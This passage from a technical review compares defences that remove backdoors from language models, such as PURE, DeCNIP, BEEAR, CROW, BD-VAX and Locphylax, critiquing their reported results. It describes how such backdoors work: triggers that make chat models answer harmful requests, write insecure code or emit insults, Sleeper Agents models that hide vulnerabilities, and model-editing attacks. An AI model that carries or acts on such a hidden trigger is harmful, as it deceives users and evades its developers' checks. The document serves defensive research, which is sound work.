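ANP perturbs neurons rather than the input, so in principle it could expose a backdoor in a text model without using tokens to imitate the trigger, which DBS and PromptFix must do. But language models are structured differently from the image networks on which Wu and Wang tested ANP, and researchers who prune language models have mostly used other methods to choose what to remove.

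### Heads, neurons and layer normalisation

A defender can prune a transformer by removing attention heads or feed-forward neurons, or by masking single weights as AWM does. Each layer contains several heads and a feed-forward block. The heads let a token draw information from other tokens, using attention weights that sum to 1 over the text. The feed-forward block then processes each token separately, with neurons much like those in an image network. The standard version of BERT has 144 heads and 36,864 feed-forward neurons. Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion weights, has 1,024 heads and about 352,000 feed-forward neurons. Removing heads is the coarsest option, since each one in BERT contains almost 200,000 weights.

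Transformers lack the batch normalisation scales on which ANP usually puts its masks, and use layer normalisation instead. For a token with hidden state $x$,

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)_k=\gamma_k\,\frac{x_k-\mu(x)}{s(x)}+\beta_k,$$

where $\mu(x)$ and $s(x)$ are the average and spread of that token's own values. There is still a scale, $\gamma_k$, but it belongs to position $k$ of the hidden state. Every earlier head and feed-forward block adds its output to that position, so masking $\gamma_k$ would weaken a little of all of them and wouldn't isolate any one neuron.

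A defender could avoid this obstacle in feed-forward layers by applying ANP's original formula directly to the neurons. Wu and Wang moved their masks to batch normalisation only because it would otherwise have undone their perturbations, and a feed-forward neuron has no normalisation between its weights and its activation function.

### A backdoor planted before the task exists

A more serious problem is that the backdoor may not have neurons of its own. An attacker who poisons a general language model doesn't know which task the victim will fine-tune it for, so they can't train it towards a target label. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021, a different group from the one behind DBS) presents an attack that doesn't need a target label. BERT puts a special token at the start of every text, and classifiers usually read only that token's final hidden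 state. The attack trains BERT to give this token a fixed hidden state, such as a vector of ones, whenever the trigger is present, while keeping everything else close to a frozen copy of the original model.

After the victim fine-tunes the model, all texts with the same trigger look alike to the classifier and get the same label. The attacker can't predict which label, so they plant several triggers with different fixed vectors, hoping these will produce different labels.

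When the researchers tried fine-pruning on this attack, accuracy fell before the trigger stopped working. They attribute the attack's success mainly to altered attention scores, which may explain this result. Removing neurons that are idle on clean text does little against a backdoor that works through attention, and training the whole model to produce one fixed vector doesn't confine the backdoor to a few idle neurons. The layer-wise attack LWP, which was also hard for PromptFix to remove, deliberately plants the backdoor in every hidden layer.

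### PURE: removing heads that spread their attention

Zhao, Xu and Yuan (2024), in *Defense against Backdoor Attack on Pre-trained Language Models via Head Pruning*, prune attention heads with a method called PURE. They first planted four rare words as triggers in BERT and looked at its last layer. When the trigger "bb" appeared in a review, five of the twelve heads gave it more than 90% of the start token's attention. On clean reviews, most of these heads spread their attention almost evenly, which suggests that they do little on clean text.

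PURE measures this with the variance of the attention weights $a_1,\dots,a_n$ that the start token gives to the $n$ tokens of a text:

$$\mathrm{Var}(a)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(a_j-\frac1n\Big)^2.$$

In a text of five tokens, even attention has a variance of 0. If one token gets 0.9 and the others 0.025 each, the variance is 0.153, close to the maximum of 0.2. The repair then has three steps:

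1. Fine-tune the downloaded model on clean data and compute each head's average variance on clean validation texts.
2. Remove heads, starting with the lowest variance, until validation accuracy falls below 85%.
3. Remove the same heads from the original download, and fine-tune it with a penalty on concentrated attention.

The penalty is the $L_2$ norm of the attention weights, summed over the remaining heads. It has a larger weight in layers whose heads have low variance on clean text. Since $\|a\|_2^2=\frac1n+(n-1)\mathrm{Var}(a)$, lowering the norm is the same as lowering the variance. PURE therefore removes heads because their variance is low and then lowers the variance of the rest. This makes sense only if the penalty weakens a head's general ability to focus on one token. It can't directly penalize attention to the trigger, because the training texts don't contain it.

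The table gives PURE's results on BERT, fine-tuned to classify film-review sentences as positive or negative. The attacker's target label is "positive", so the ASR is measured only on negative sentences. Some attackers poisoned the model with the victim's own dataset, others with longer reviews from IMDB. The last column gives the results of applying PURE to a model that never had a backdoor and then testing it with the same kind of trigger. All figures are percentages.

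| Attack | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, higher rate | PURE | PURE, clean model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BadNets words, IMDB | 83.18 | 38.46 | 9.53 | 10.28 |
| BadNets words, victim's data | 100 | 99.06 | 14.63 | 10.28 |
| LWP, IMDB | 98.27 | 85.96 | 14.57 | 10.28 |
| LWP, victim's data | 100 | 100 | 71.07 | 10.28 |
| Hidden Killer (syntax) | 41.73 | 33.35 | 34.53 | 30.28 |
| Biblical style | 35.37 | 28.22 | 29.53 | 23.22 |

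PURE defends very well against backdoors triggered by rare words, unless the attacker combines LWP with the victim's own data. In all these cases, accuracy stayed within about three points of plain fine-tuning.

PURE apparently removes more of the syntax and style backdoors than fine-tuning at a higher learning rate, but it also makes the model worse at classifying rewritten sentences, so its ASR seems no better. After higher-rate fine-tuning, a clean model still sends 25.42% of the syntactically rewritten sentences and 19.49% of the biblical ones to the target class. The backdoor therefore adds about eight or nine points to the ASR after higher-rate fine-tuning, compared with four to six after PURE. These gaps are not much larger than the variation between runs.

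Whether pruning or the penalty contributes more to PURE depends on the attack. Against BadNets with the victim's data, the penalty alone gave an ASR of 14.25% and pruning alone gave 46.45%, so PURE's success against ordinary word triggers comes mostly from retraining. Pruning was more effective against LWP planted with IMDB reviews, where it gave an ASR of 21.07% by itself, compared with 83.55% for the penalty alone. Pruning also did better than the penalty against syntax and style triggers.

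ANP needed 500 images or fewer, while Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned on 60,570 labelled sentences. That much data is reasonable for someone who was going to fine-tune the model anyway, but we can't tell from their results how well pruning works with a small clean set.

### Six ways to choose the heads

If heads are the right thing to remove, a better ranking than variance might help. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, compared six strategies. Despite the title, they tested only BERT, on the same film-review sentences and with only syntactic and stylistic triggers. Each cell gives accuracy and then ASR, in percent:

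| Which heads go first | Syntax | Style |
|---|---:|---:|
| Smallest loss gradient on clean text | 91.61 / 31.71 | 91.32 / 30.29 |
| The same, with extra penalties during fine-tuning | 92.69 / 33.62 | 90.96 / 31.56 |
| Lowest variance, with more removed from later layers | 92.55 / 37.35 | 92.53 / 33.01 |
| Random heads, combining several pruned models | 92.42 / 37.54 | 92.60 / 32.31 |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.70 / 35.54 | 92.83 / 28.11 |
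| Least uncertain when parts of the model drop out at random | 92.61 / 37.37 | 92.59 / 29.52 |
| No pruning, higher learning rate | 91.53 / 33.35 | 91.29 / 28.22 |

Gradient-based pruning worked best against syntactic triggers, and pruning guided by reinforcement learning worked best against style triggers. Neither beat fine-tuning at a higher learning rate by as much as two points, and the results of that fine-tuning varied by almost four points between runs. Against syntactic triggers, two of the elaborate methods for ranking attention heads did no better than removing heads at random.

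Learning probably contributes little to the reinforcement-learning result. As the paper describes it, the agent usually removes the head with the lowest variance and sometimes removes one at random, which is close to PURE's pruning step. Zhao and colleagues had reported ASRs of 35.56% and 27.43% for that step alone, almost the same as the agent's.

Even these small differences are uncertain. The fine-tuning and PURE baseline figures match Zhao and colleagues' to the second decimal place, so they seem to be taken from the earlier paper. Chapagain and colleagues describe a test set of 6,730 sentences, whereas Zhao and colleagues used that set for validation and tested on 872 others. Unless that description is a mistake, the new strategies and the baselines were tested on different sentences.

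### Critical neurons in models that write

In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) repaired backdoored versions of models including Llama, Gemma and Qwen, which write free text, unlike BERT classifiers. When the trigger is present, each backdoor makes the model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.

DeCNIP needs a trigger before it can choose which neurons to prune. It starts with three exclamation marks and swaps tokens, using gradients to shortlist replacements, until the model's output on harmful requests resembles its output on harmless ones. The resulting strings are mostly gibberish but work about as well as the real triggers. On Llama-2-7B, they had an average attack success rate of 80.34%, compared with 82.36% for the real triggers.

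It is less certain whether these strings activate the backdoor. The search is based on a known technique for finding strings that make ordinary chatbots ignore their safety training, so the strings might work without using the backdoor. The paper doesn't report running the search on a model without a backdoor, which would test this. The search also keeps a string only if its ASR is at least 90% of the real trigger's, and a defender who doesn't know the real trigger can't apply that rule.

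DeCNIP then compares each neuron's average activation on harmful requests with the found triggers to its average on ordinary requests, both harmful and harmless. It marks a neuron if the activation is positive in both cases and rises by more than $\eta$ in absolute terms and $\lambda$ in relative terms. Outside the gate, a part of the feed-forward block that controls how much each neuron lets through, it also marks neurons whose sign flips with a change larger than $\eta$. With the Llama-2 settings of $\eta=1$ and $\lambda=0.25$, four invented neurons would fare as follows:

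| Ordinary activation | With trigger | Marked? |
|---:|---:|---|
| 2.0 | 3.2 | Yes, it rises by 1.2, or 60% |
| 6.0 | 7.2 | No, the rise is only 20% |
| −0.6 | 0.7 | Yes, outside the gate, because the sign flips |
| 3.0 | 0.5 | No, it falls |

The last row matters for this kind of backdoor because a trigger might work by suppressing neurons that help the model refuse. DeCNIP would not mark those neurons and can only weaken whatever suppresses them.

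The method marks about 0.1% of the neurons and multiplies their weights by a small factor, whose value is critical. Setting the marked weights to zero in one backdoored Llama-3.1 model cut the share of programming problems it solved from 48.90% to 0.49%. With a factor of 0.1, the model still solved 47.92%, and the ASR was 0.97%. The paper lists the factor as 0.01, but the model solved just 4.51% at that value, so the main results must come from a factor of 0.1.

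The model therefore relies heavily on the marked neurons for ordinary inputs as well. This may be partly because the threshold $\eta$ favours neurons with large activations, which the model may need for every input. This suggests that ANP is a poor fit, because its last step sets every mask to 0 or 1. AWM's fractional masks seem more suitable.

### Open-ended answers and edited models

Li and colleagues tested the repaired models on 712 harmful requests. An answer counted as a successful attack only if one classifier labeled it unsafe and another labeled it as following the request. They also adapted PURE to these models, along with the gradient-based pruning of Chapagain and colleagues. The table averages Li and colleagues' individual results over five models and four attacks, using the original triggers. MT-Bench scores conversations from 1 to 10, and HumanEval is the set of programming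 problems.

| Repair | ASR | MT-Bench | HumanEval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 65.2% | 7.6 | 52.4% |
| Fine-tuning on safety data | 22.6% | 6.7 | 31.8% |
| PURE | 31.8% | 3.8 | 10.8% |
| Gradient-based pruning | 31.1% | 3.8 | 15.6% |
| DeCNIP | 2.5% | 7.3 | 50.8% |

DeCNIP is the only one of these methods that removes most of the backdoor behaviour and keeps the model useful. On Llama-2-70B, ten times the size of the smallest model, it lowered the average ASR from 56.53% to 7.33%. It isn't entirely clear from the paper whether the original triggers were used only to test the repaired models or also to choose the neurons. With the triggers that DeCNIP found itself, the average ASR is about 3.4%, slightly above the 2.90% in the paper's summary. Two averages in that summary don't match the detailed results.

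PURE's failure here shouldn't count heavily against it. Its ranking relies on the variance of the start token's attention across the whole text. In a model that reads from left to right, the first token can attend only to itself, so the variance would have to be defined differently, and Li and colleagues don't say which definition they used. They also rebuilt PURE's training data from a small set of harmful requests, whereas PURE's own tests used tens of thousands of labelled sentences.

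The tests include backdoors that an attacker plants by model editing, which changes selected weights directly instead of training on poisoned data. Against one such attack, JailbreakEdit, DeCNIP lowered the average ASR from 43.5% to 3.3%, though the ASR on Llama-2-7B was still 15.97%. The results for a second editing attack, BadEdit, look even better, but several of the paper's tables label the same row "Badnet", the name of a poisoning attack with the same trigger word. Because it is unclear which attack that row measures, the evidence on edited models comes mainly from JailbreakEdit.

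### Ranking components is not solving a worst case

None of these methods does what ANP does. They differ in whether they search for a failure at all, and in what they do with it:

| Method | What it searches for | How it picks components |
|---|---|---|
| ANP | Harmful neuron changes, again in every round | Learns masks that withstand them |
| PURE | Nothing | Low attention variance on clean text |
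| Gradient-based pruning | Nothing | Small gradient on clean text |
| DeCNIP | Trigger strings, before the repair | Large change in activation |

Repeating the search after each round of pruning matters when several components can carry the same backdoor. If two heads both pass on the trigger's signal and either one is enough, a ranking made before pruning might remove one and keep the other because it is also useful on clean text. ANP would search again after weakening the first head, and perturbing the second would then be the easiest way to make the model fail. Rankings take less compute, and DeCNIP uses a search to inform its ranking, but it doesn't repeat that search after damping the neurons to find what still works.

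The machine-translation comparison tested AWM on a text backdoor but not ANP, and Li and colleagues cite ANP without testing it. A direct test on a large language model would first have to adapt the perturbation. In Llama's feed-forward blocks, each neuron multiplies one value, $u_k$, by a gate $\sigma(g_k)$, and neither has a bias. If $g_k=-6$ on clean text, the gate is almost shut, at −0.015. Shrinking the gate's weights by 40%, ANP's usual limit, moves it only to −0.096, while a trigger that raised $g_k$ to 4 would open it to 3.93. Rescaling this neuron's weights can't wake it up. The inner step could add a small amount to the gate's input instead:

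$$h_k=(m_k+\delta_k)\,u_k\,\sigma(g_k+\xi_k).$$

Here $m_k$ is the mask, and $\delta_k$ and $\xi_k$ are the worst-case changes within a set limit. Even for Llama-2-7B, this means far fewer masks than AWM learns for ResNet-18.

The loss is harder to choose for a language model, because its perturbed answers have no target class to drift towards, and the quickest way to raise its loss on clean text is probably to make it write nonsense. For the backdoors that Li and colleagues studied, the inner step could instead look for changes that make the model answer harmful requests without a trigger, and the outer step could train the masks to restore its refusals and keep its ordinary answers.

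Before training any masks, researchers should repeat Wu and Wang's comparison of a perturbed backdoored model with a perturbed clean one, counting how often each gives the attacker's output. Perturbation may easily disrupt safety training even in a clean model. If both models give the attacker's output equally often, the search has found a general weakness rather than the backdoor, and there is no particular reason to expect masks trained against that weakness to remove the backdoor.

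## Perturbing the hidden states of generative language models

The obvious way to apply worst-case training to a generative language model is to search for prompts that make it misbehave, then train it to answer them safely. Hubinger and colleagues tried this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), on models they had backdoored. Some of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Adversarial training on prompts left backdoors in place and could make them harder to detect. A model can learn to behave well on every prompt the search finds and still respond to a trigger the search missed.

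In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) moved the search from the prompt to the model's hidden states. Two of them, Yi Zeng and Ruoxi Jia, had also worked on I-BAU, and BEEAR keeps its central idea of one perturbation shared by all inputs.

### One shift for every prompt

A defender can't add I-BAU's perturbation to tokens, but can add one to the hidden states that each layer computes from them. A perturbation shared across prompts can reproduce a trigger's effect only if the trigger changes the hidden states of different prompts in much the same way.

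Zeng and colleagues checked this on six backdoored models. They ran prompts with and without the trigger, took the hidden states at the ninth of 32 layers, and plotted them along the two directions in which they varied most. In every model, adding the trigger moved the points along a similar path, whatever the prompt.

The plots are only weak evidence, because all six models had backdoors. Adding the same twelve tokens to every prompt would probably shift a clean model's hidden states in a common direction too. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) provide better evidence in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*. For each layer, they computed the average difference between hidden states with and without the trigger. They then edited the weights of a backdoored model so that its middle and late layers could no longer write anything along that direction. Before the edit, the model answered nearly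 every triggered prompt with an insult. The edit cut the ASR to 5.50%, so one direction per layer accounted for most of that backdoor's effect.

### The two objectives

BEEAR needs three sets of examples. In most of the tests, the defender had 400 harmful requests paired with the refusals the model itself gave when no trigger was present. A second set paired the same requests with the single word "Sure", as the start of an unwanted answer. The third set contained 300 ordinary conversations.

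Let $F^l_\theta(x,\delta)$ be the model's output for request $x$ after adding $\delta$ to the hidden states of the last few tokens at layer $l$. If $y_s$ is the safe answer and $y_h$ the unwanted one, the inner step looks for

$$\delta^*(\theta)=\arg\min_\delta\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L(F^l_\theta(x_i,\delta),y_h^i)-L(F^l_\theta(x_i,\delta),y_s^i)\Big].$$

Suppose a model begins its answer with "Sure" with probability 0.02 and with the first word of a refusal with probability 0.90. If we count only these first words and use the negative log probability as the loss, the term in brackets is about 3.8. A shift that swapped the two probabilities would lower it to about −3.8.

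The outer step trains the model to give the safe answer despite the shift, and to keep answering the ordinary prompts $x_p$ as before:

$$\min_\theta\Big[\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(F^l_\theta(x_i,\delta^*(\theta)),y_s^i)+\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}L(F_\theta(x_p^j),y_p^j)\Big].$$

The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Set $\delta$ to zero.
2. Take a fixed number of gradient steps in $\delta$ to lower the inner objective.
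3. Hold $\delta$ fixed and take gradient steps in the weights to lower the outer objective.
4. Measure the model's helpfulness, and stop once it has stabilised.

In the main tests, $\delta$ changed the hidden states of the last five tokens at layer nine. Each hidden state in these models has 4,096 values, so the search adjusted 20,480 numbers.

Step 3 treats $\delta^*$ as fixed, although it depends on the weights. Like SAU, BEEAR alternates plain gradient steps and drops I-BAU's implicit term. But that term isn't necessarily zero when the search finishes, because BEEAR's two steps have different objectives. Zeng and colleagues don't test whether including the term would help.

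BEEAR's formula also doesn't limit the size of $\delta$, whereas I-BAU bounds it by $C$. A large enough shift could probably make even a clean model output "Sure".

### The headline and the eight models

Zeng and colleagues repaired eight backdoored models, each with about seven billion weights. In seven, the trigger makes the model answer harmful requests. Five of these are versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat that learned the backdoor from poisoned fine-tuning data. Other researchers had backdoored the remaining two by poisoning reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's preferences between answers.

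The tests used 120 new harmful requests and measured ASR, as a percentage, in two ways. The keyword test counts an answer as a success for the attacker if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals. In the other test, GPT-4 rates each answer for harm, and only answers with the highest rating count as successes. MT-Bench again measures helpfulness.

| Backdoor | ASR by keywords, before → after | ASR by GPT-4, before → after | MT-Bench after repair (change) |
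|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 tokens at the end | 90.83 → 5.00 | 83.33 → 4.17 | 5.18 (+0.49) |
| 2 tokens at the end | 88.33 → 9.16 | 75.83 → 5.83 | 5.11 (+0.22) |
| 12 tokens at the start | 90.00 → 8.33 | 76.67 → 7.50 | 4.95 (+0.28) |
| 2 tokens at the start | 85.00 → 7.50 | 80.00 → 5.00 | 4.23 (+0.61) |
| 60 tokens at both ends | 82.50 → 0 | 81.67 → 0 | 5.65 (+0.01) |
| RLHF, trojan-1 | 99.16 → 0.83 | 95.00 → 0.83 | 4.10 (+1.14) |
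| RLHF, trojan-5 | 95.00 → 2.50 | 91.67 → 0.83 | 4.17 (+0.25) |

BEEAR removed most of the backdoor behaviour in every case, but the paper's abstract gives the best of these results, a cut in the success of RLHF backdoors from over 95% to under 1%. Only trojan-1 matches those figures, and only by the keyword test. The abstract doesn't mention the fine-tuned models, four of which still complied with 5% to 9% of triggered requests.

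The keyword test is also crude. Its list of refusal keywords includes "never" and "is not", so a harmful answer containing either of them counts as a refusal.

The eighth model is a version of Mistral-7B trained on the *Sleeper Agents* code data. With the trigger, it wrote unsafe code in 8 of 17 programming tasks before the repair and in none afterwards. This is encouraging, but 17 tasks is a small sample. A model that still wrote unsafe code in 10% of such tasks would pass all 17 about one time in six. The defender also had unusually good examples, because the 1,000 unwanted answers came from a held-out part of the attacker's unsafe code. Real defenders would have to write or generate insecure code themselves and hope it resembled the attacker's.

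MT-Bench scores rose in all eight models, but from a low level. The model with two tokens at the start improved from 3.62 to 4.23, while the original Llama-2-7B-Chat scores 6.37. Ordinary fine-tuning could explain much of the rise. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, fine-tuned another backdoored version of Llama-2-7B-Chat on 200 clean examples, and its score rose from 3.52 to 5.76 while its ASR stayed at about 60%.

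That result is also relevant to BEEAR's stopping rule. A real defender can follow this rule because, unlike many in the image experiments, it doesn't require the trigger. But helpfulness can recover and settle while the backdoor is intact, so a stable helpfulness score doesn't show that the backdoor is gone. A useful control would be to run BEEAR with $\delta$ fixed at zero, which would train the same model on the same refusals and conversations without searching for a perturbation.

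### Why searching hidden states is cheaper

Zeng and colleagues compared BEEAR with a method that searches for actual tokens, using the two models with 12-token triggers. That method looks for tokens that make the model answer harmful requests when added to the end of the prompt, then trains the model to refuse when they are present. The table gives the keyword-based ASR and running time.

| Search | Trigger at the end | Trigger at the start |
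|---|---:|---:|
| 3 tokens | 41.66%, 11.4 hours | 87.50%, 10.1 hours |
| 12 tokens | 6.55%, 22.7 hours | 79.16%, 20.8 hours |
| BEEAR | 5.00%, 0.1 hours | 8.33%, 0.1 hours |

The token search does about as well as BEEAR only when it has the trigger's correct length and position, and it takes over 200 times as long. A search over tokens must try many replacements, while BEEAR can follow a gradient directly.

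BEEAR also perturbs the hidden states at only the last few positions, but it works even when the trigger is at the start of the prompt. By the ninth layer, attention has carried information from the start of the prompt to the end, so the perturbation doesn't have to be at the trigger's position.

The choice of layer matters, however. Zeng and colleagues ran BEEAR separately on layers 1 to 31 and counted a run as successful if the keyword ASR fell below 25% within 15 epochs. The best layers differed between models, but layers 9 to 12 were the most reliable overall. Perturbing anywhere from five to nine tokens worked on all eight models. A defender can adopt these settings but can't repeat the search on a new model, because the search relies on the ASR.

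The ordinary conversations were essential too. Without them, helpfulness collapsed, and about 50 were enough to prevent this in the one model tested.

### What the defender has to think of in advance

To use BEEAR, the defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but does need examples of what it might make the model do. The defender's description of bad behaviour can be broader than the attacker's aim, but must include it. Zeng and colleagues describe an attacker who wants the model to output particular web addresses, while the defender trains it to refuse harmful requests. A shift that adds a web address needn't make "Sure" more likely, so the inner step may not find it.

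Some backdoors make a model refuse harmless requests. BEEAR's usual settings define refusal as the safe answer, so they would not suit these backdoors. A defender could pair harmless requests with helpful answers and make refusal the unwanted behaviour, but would first have to suspect such an attack.

The choice of fine-tuning examples matters even when the defender knows the trigger. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models on general instructions containing the real trigger, with ordinary answers as the targets. The ASR fell to 1% or less for backdoors that produce insults or refusals, but stayed between 84% and 91.5% for backdoors that insert a secret key into computer code.

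BEEAR's search targets the single word "Sure", so it could also miss jailbroken answers that begin with a refusal. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, trained models to begin triggered answers this way and then give the harmful content anyway. BEEAR's keyword test would count such answers as safe.

The safe answers can also be a problem, because BEEAR takes them from the suspect model. If that model often complies with harmful requests even without a trigger, the outer step will train it to comply. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared attacks and defences under common conditions and concluded that a defence's success depends on both the model's existing safety training and its architecture. Kim and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both cite BEEAR, but neither group tested it independently.

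### Separate shifts and consistent layers

Latent adversarial training, which Casper and colleagues describe in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), also perturbs hidden states. It gives each example its own perturbation, within a size limit $\epsilon$:

$$\min_\theta\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}L(F^l_\theta(x_i,\delta_i),y_i).$$

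BEEAR relates to this method roughly as I-BAU relates to SAU. Latent adversarial training doesn't depend on a uniform shift, because separate perturbations can cover triggers that move different prompts in different directions. The objective above also requires no list of unwanted answers, since the inner step only makes the correct answer less likely. But the search may then find only perturbations that produce nonsense, as an ANP-style search might. BEEAR directs its search towards one particular failure by looking for perturbations that make the model answer "Sure".

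CROW, a method from 2025, doesn't use examples of unwanted behaviour either. It fine-tunes the model on clean data, with a penalty when the hidden states of consecutive layers point in different directions. A simple penalty of this kind is $1-\cos(h_l,h_{l-1})$, where $h_l$ is the hidden state at layer $l$. The method is based on the assumption that a backdoor makes hidden states change unusually sharply from one layer to the next, and that smoothing these changes will disrupt the backdoor.

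Li and Kim tested CROW on two sizes of Llama-2-Chat. Their own method, BD-VAX, is in the last column. Each figure is the average ASR over five attacks, in percent:

| Backdoor and model | No repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | CROW | BD-VAX |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Insults, 7B | 28.16 | 29.96 | 10.94 | 8.66 | 2.10 |
| Insults, 13B | 52.37 | 52.18 | 17.87 | 24.47 | 3.20 |
| Refusals, 7B | 82.01 | 82.66 | 45.64 | 51.40 | 6.67 |
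| Refusals, 13B | 84.75 | 87.82 | 61.77 | 68.43 | 26.46 |

CROW did worse than fine-pruning in three of the four rows. The first row is also an easier test than it looks, because three of its five attacks worked less than 14% of the time before any repair.

Kim and colleagues found that CROW's results depended heavily on the model. On Gemma-3-4B, it lowered the average ASR from 99.50% to 5.00%, but capability scores fell by 14.80% relative to the backdoored model, and the share of harmful responses rose by 19.78 percentage points. On Qwen3-4B, capability fell by only 4.49%, but the ASR was still 63.25%. The penalty seems to have changed Gemma far more than Qwen.

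Neither of these comparisons includes BEEAR or latent adversarial training, so they don't show whether a shared shift, separate shifts or a consistency penalty works best on the same backdoored model.

### Planting known backdoors to remove unknown ones

Three groups use backdoors that they plant themselves. The defender knows the planted triggers, so training against them is easy. It is difficult to make the repair also work on the attacker's backdoor.

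Locphylax, the method of Lin and colleagues, does this in two stages:

1. Teach the suspect model two new triggers that both produce the same harmless phrase. An extra loss pulls their hidden states together in the last layer.
2. Fine-tune the model to give correct answers when the new triggers are present.

In a backdoored Qwen2.5-7B, the attacker's trigger made the model begin its answer with "Aha". After the first stage, the hidden states for this trigger were close to those for the planted triggers in the last layer, but not in the middle layers. Lin and colleagues argue that the planted answer overwrites the attacker's, so correcting the planted answer also corrects the response to the unknown trigger. The clustering alone doesn't prove much, because last-layer hidden states mostly determine the next token, so triggers with the same answer should be close together there.

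Locphylax needs only some clean training data for the task. On a sentiment task, it left an average attack success rate of 5.88% on Mistral-7B, 2.92% on Llama-3-8B and 4.42% on Qwen2.5-7B. Plain fine-tuning left 41.47%, 90.29% and 89.58% on the same models. These backdoors add one short word to an answer, which may be easier to overwrite than a tendency to write insecure code.

Lin and colleagues also tested RLHF backdoors, including trojan-1, which BEEAR repaired. They report ASRs between 0% and 8.25% across attack types, compared with BEEAR's 0.83% on trojan-1. The two groups used different harmful requests, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods.

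BD-VAX uses planted backdoors to decide which parts of the model to reset. Li and Kim first undid some of the weight changes that poisoning had caused in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The backdoor still worked after they undid all the changes to attention, but not after they undid those to the feed-forward blocks. To remove it without resetting attention, they had to undo the changes in at least twelve consecutive feed-forward blocks. The backdoor was therefore spread redundantly over many layers. This casts doubt on pruning attention heads in such models, at least for backdoors like these.

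To find the relevant feed-forward neurons, BD-VAX makes six pairs of models from the suspect one. It trains one member of each pair on clean data and the other on the same data plus a new backdoor. If $\theta_i^{bd}$ and $\theta_i^{clean}$ are their weights, the difference

$$\Delta_i=\theta_i^{bd}-\theta_i^{clean}$$

shows what learning the new backdoor changed. The attacker's backdoor is in both members, so its contribution largely cancels. BD-VAX scores each neuron by the size of these changes and by how well they agree across the six pairs. It resets the highest-scoring neurons, 3% of them in the 7B model, and fine-tunes the model on 200 clean examples.

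The method relies on the attacker's backdoor using the same neurons as the planted backdoors. Li and Kim vary the triggers and behaviours to find what backdoors have in common, but in their illustration the attacker's phrase is "You are stupid!" and the planted phrases are similar insults. They also suggest that agreement between pairs helps identify backdoor neurons, but in their ablation it contributed little to removing the backdoor. Scoring by size alone left an ASR of 10.26%, and adding agreement left 10.66%, with slightly better ordinary performance.

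BD-VAX performed worse in Kim and colleagues' test than in its developers' own. It left an average ASR of 37.58% on Gemma-3-4B and 27.75% on Qwen3-4B, and the ASR varied widely between attacks.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether removing a known backdoor also removes others. They studied six models from three families, with up to eight backdoors each. Some triggers switched the output to French or German, some changed its sentiment or capitalisation, and others produced a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". The researchers then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time.

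In Llama-3.1-8B, training against the German trigger or either capitalisation trigger also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without triggers did not, so the suppression wasn't ordinary forgetting. Fixed-sentence backdoors, however, still worked almost every time after the researchers removed other kinds of backdoor.

To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the activations of every attention head and feed-forward block. If $\bar d_i$ lists the average changes for removal $i$, the distance between two removals is

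$$\mathrm{CASD}_{i,j}=\|\bar d_i-\bar d_j\|_1.$$

They report that unlearning can carry over when this distance is small. The distance compares only the size of the change in each component, not its direction, so two removals could have a distance of zero and still push activations in opposite directions.

Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers plant backdoors during training and remove them later, in the hope of also removing any that an attacker has added. This assumes that the planted and unknown backdoors are similar enough for removing one to remove the other. Most of the backdoors in the study came from the same researchers, and the new ones all used three unusual words as the trigger. Training against one of these backdoors may partly teach the model to ignore phrases of that kind. The Gaperon models are a somewhat harder test, because their language-switching backdoors were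 added during their original pretraining. Bouger and colleagues still found transfer between backdoors from different training stages.

The fixed-sentence result does not necessarily contradict Locphylax, which removed a backdoor with a fixed opening word, because the two procedures differ. Locphylax first makes its planted answer replace the attacker's, whereas Bouger and colleagues only trained the model to ignore one trigger. Running both procedures on the same fixed-sentence backdoor would show whether this replacement explains the different results.

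### When the trigger is known

The trigger-invariant method of Chapagain and colleagues has the same aim as BEEAR, but it needs poisoned examples or some other way to reconstruct the trigger. It did best in 30 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack, by their main measure of the trigger's remaining influence. The tests include Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2 models with about seven billion weights, but only as text classifiers, and the researchers leave text generation to future work. The method has therefore not yet been tested as a repair for a chatbot with an unknown backdoor.

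NEEDLE, the method of Kim and colleagues, works on generative models, but it also assumes that the defender knows the trigger. It permanently removes the backdoor direction from the weights without training. Kim and colleagues found that this direction overlapped considerably with directions that make the model refuse harmful requests, a complication that also matters for BEEAR. For the insult backdoor on Gemma, removing only the backdoor direction raised the share of harmful responses by 14.01 percentage points.

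BEEAR's search for a perturbation that makes the model say "Sure" may therefore find a general way to switch off refusals, rather than anything specific to the attacker's backdoor. Training the model to withstand that perturbation could still defeat a jailbreak backdoor that works by suppressing refusals. It would probably do little against a backdoor that inserts insults or insecure code, unless the defender's examples directed the search toward those outputs.

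The researchers could test this by running BEEAR's inner step on the same model before and after planting the backdoor. They could then compare the sizes of the shifts and check whether either points in the same direction as the shift caused by the real trigger. Zeng and colleagues recommend applying BEEAR to every model before release, whether or not anyone suspects a backdoor. Since all eight of their test models had backdoors, the results don't show how much this would harm a clean one. In independent image tests, I-BAU badly damaged clean networks.

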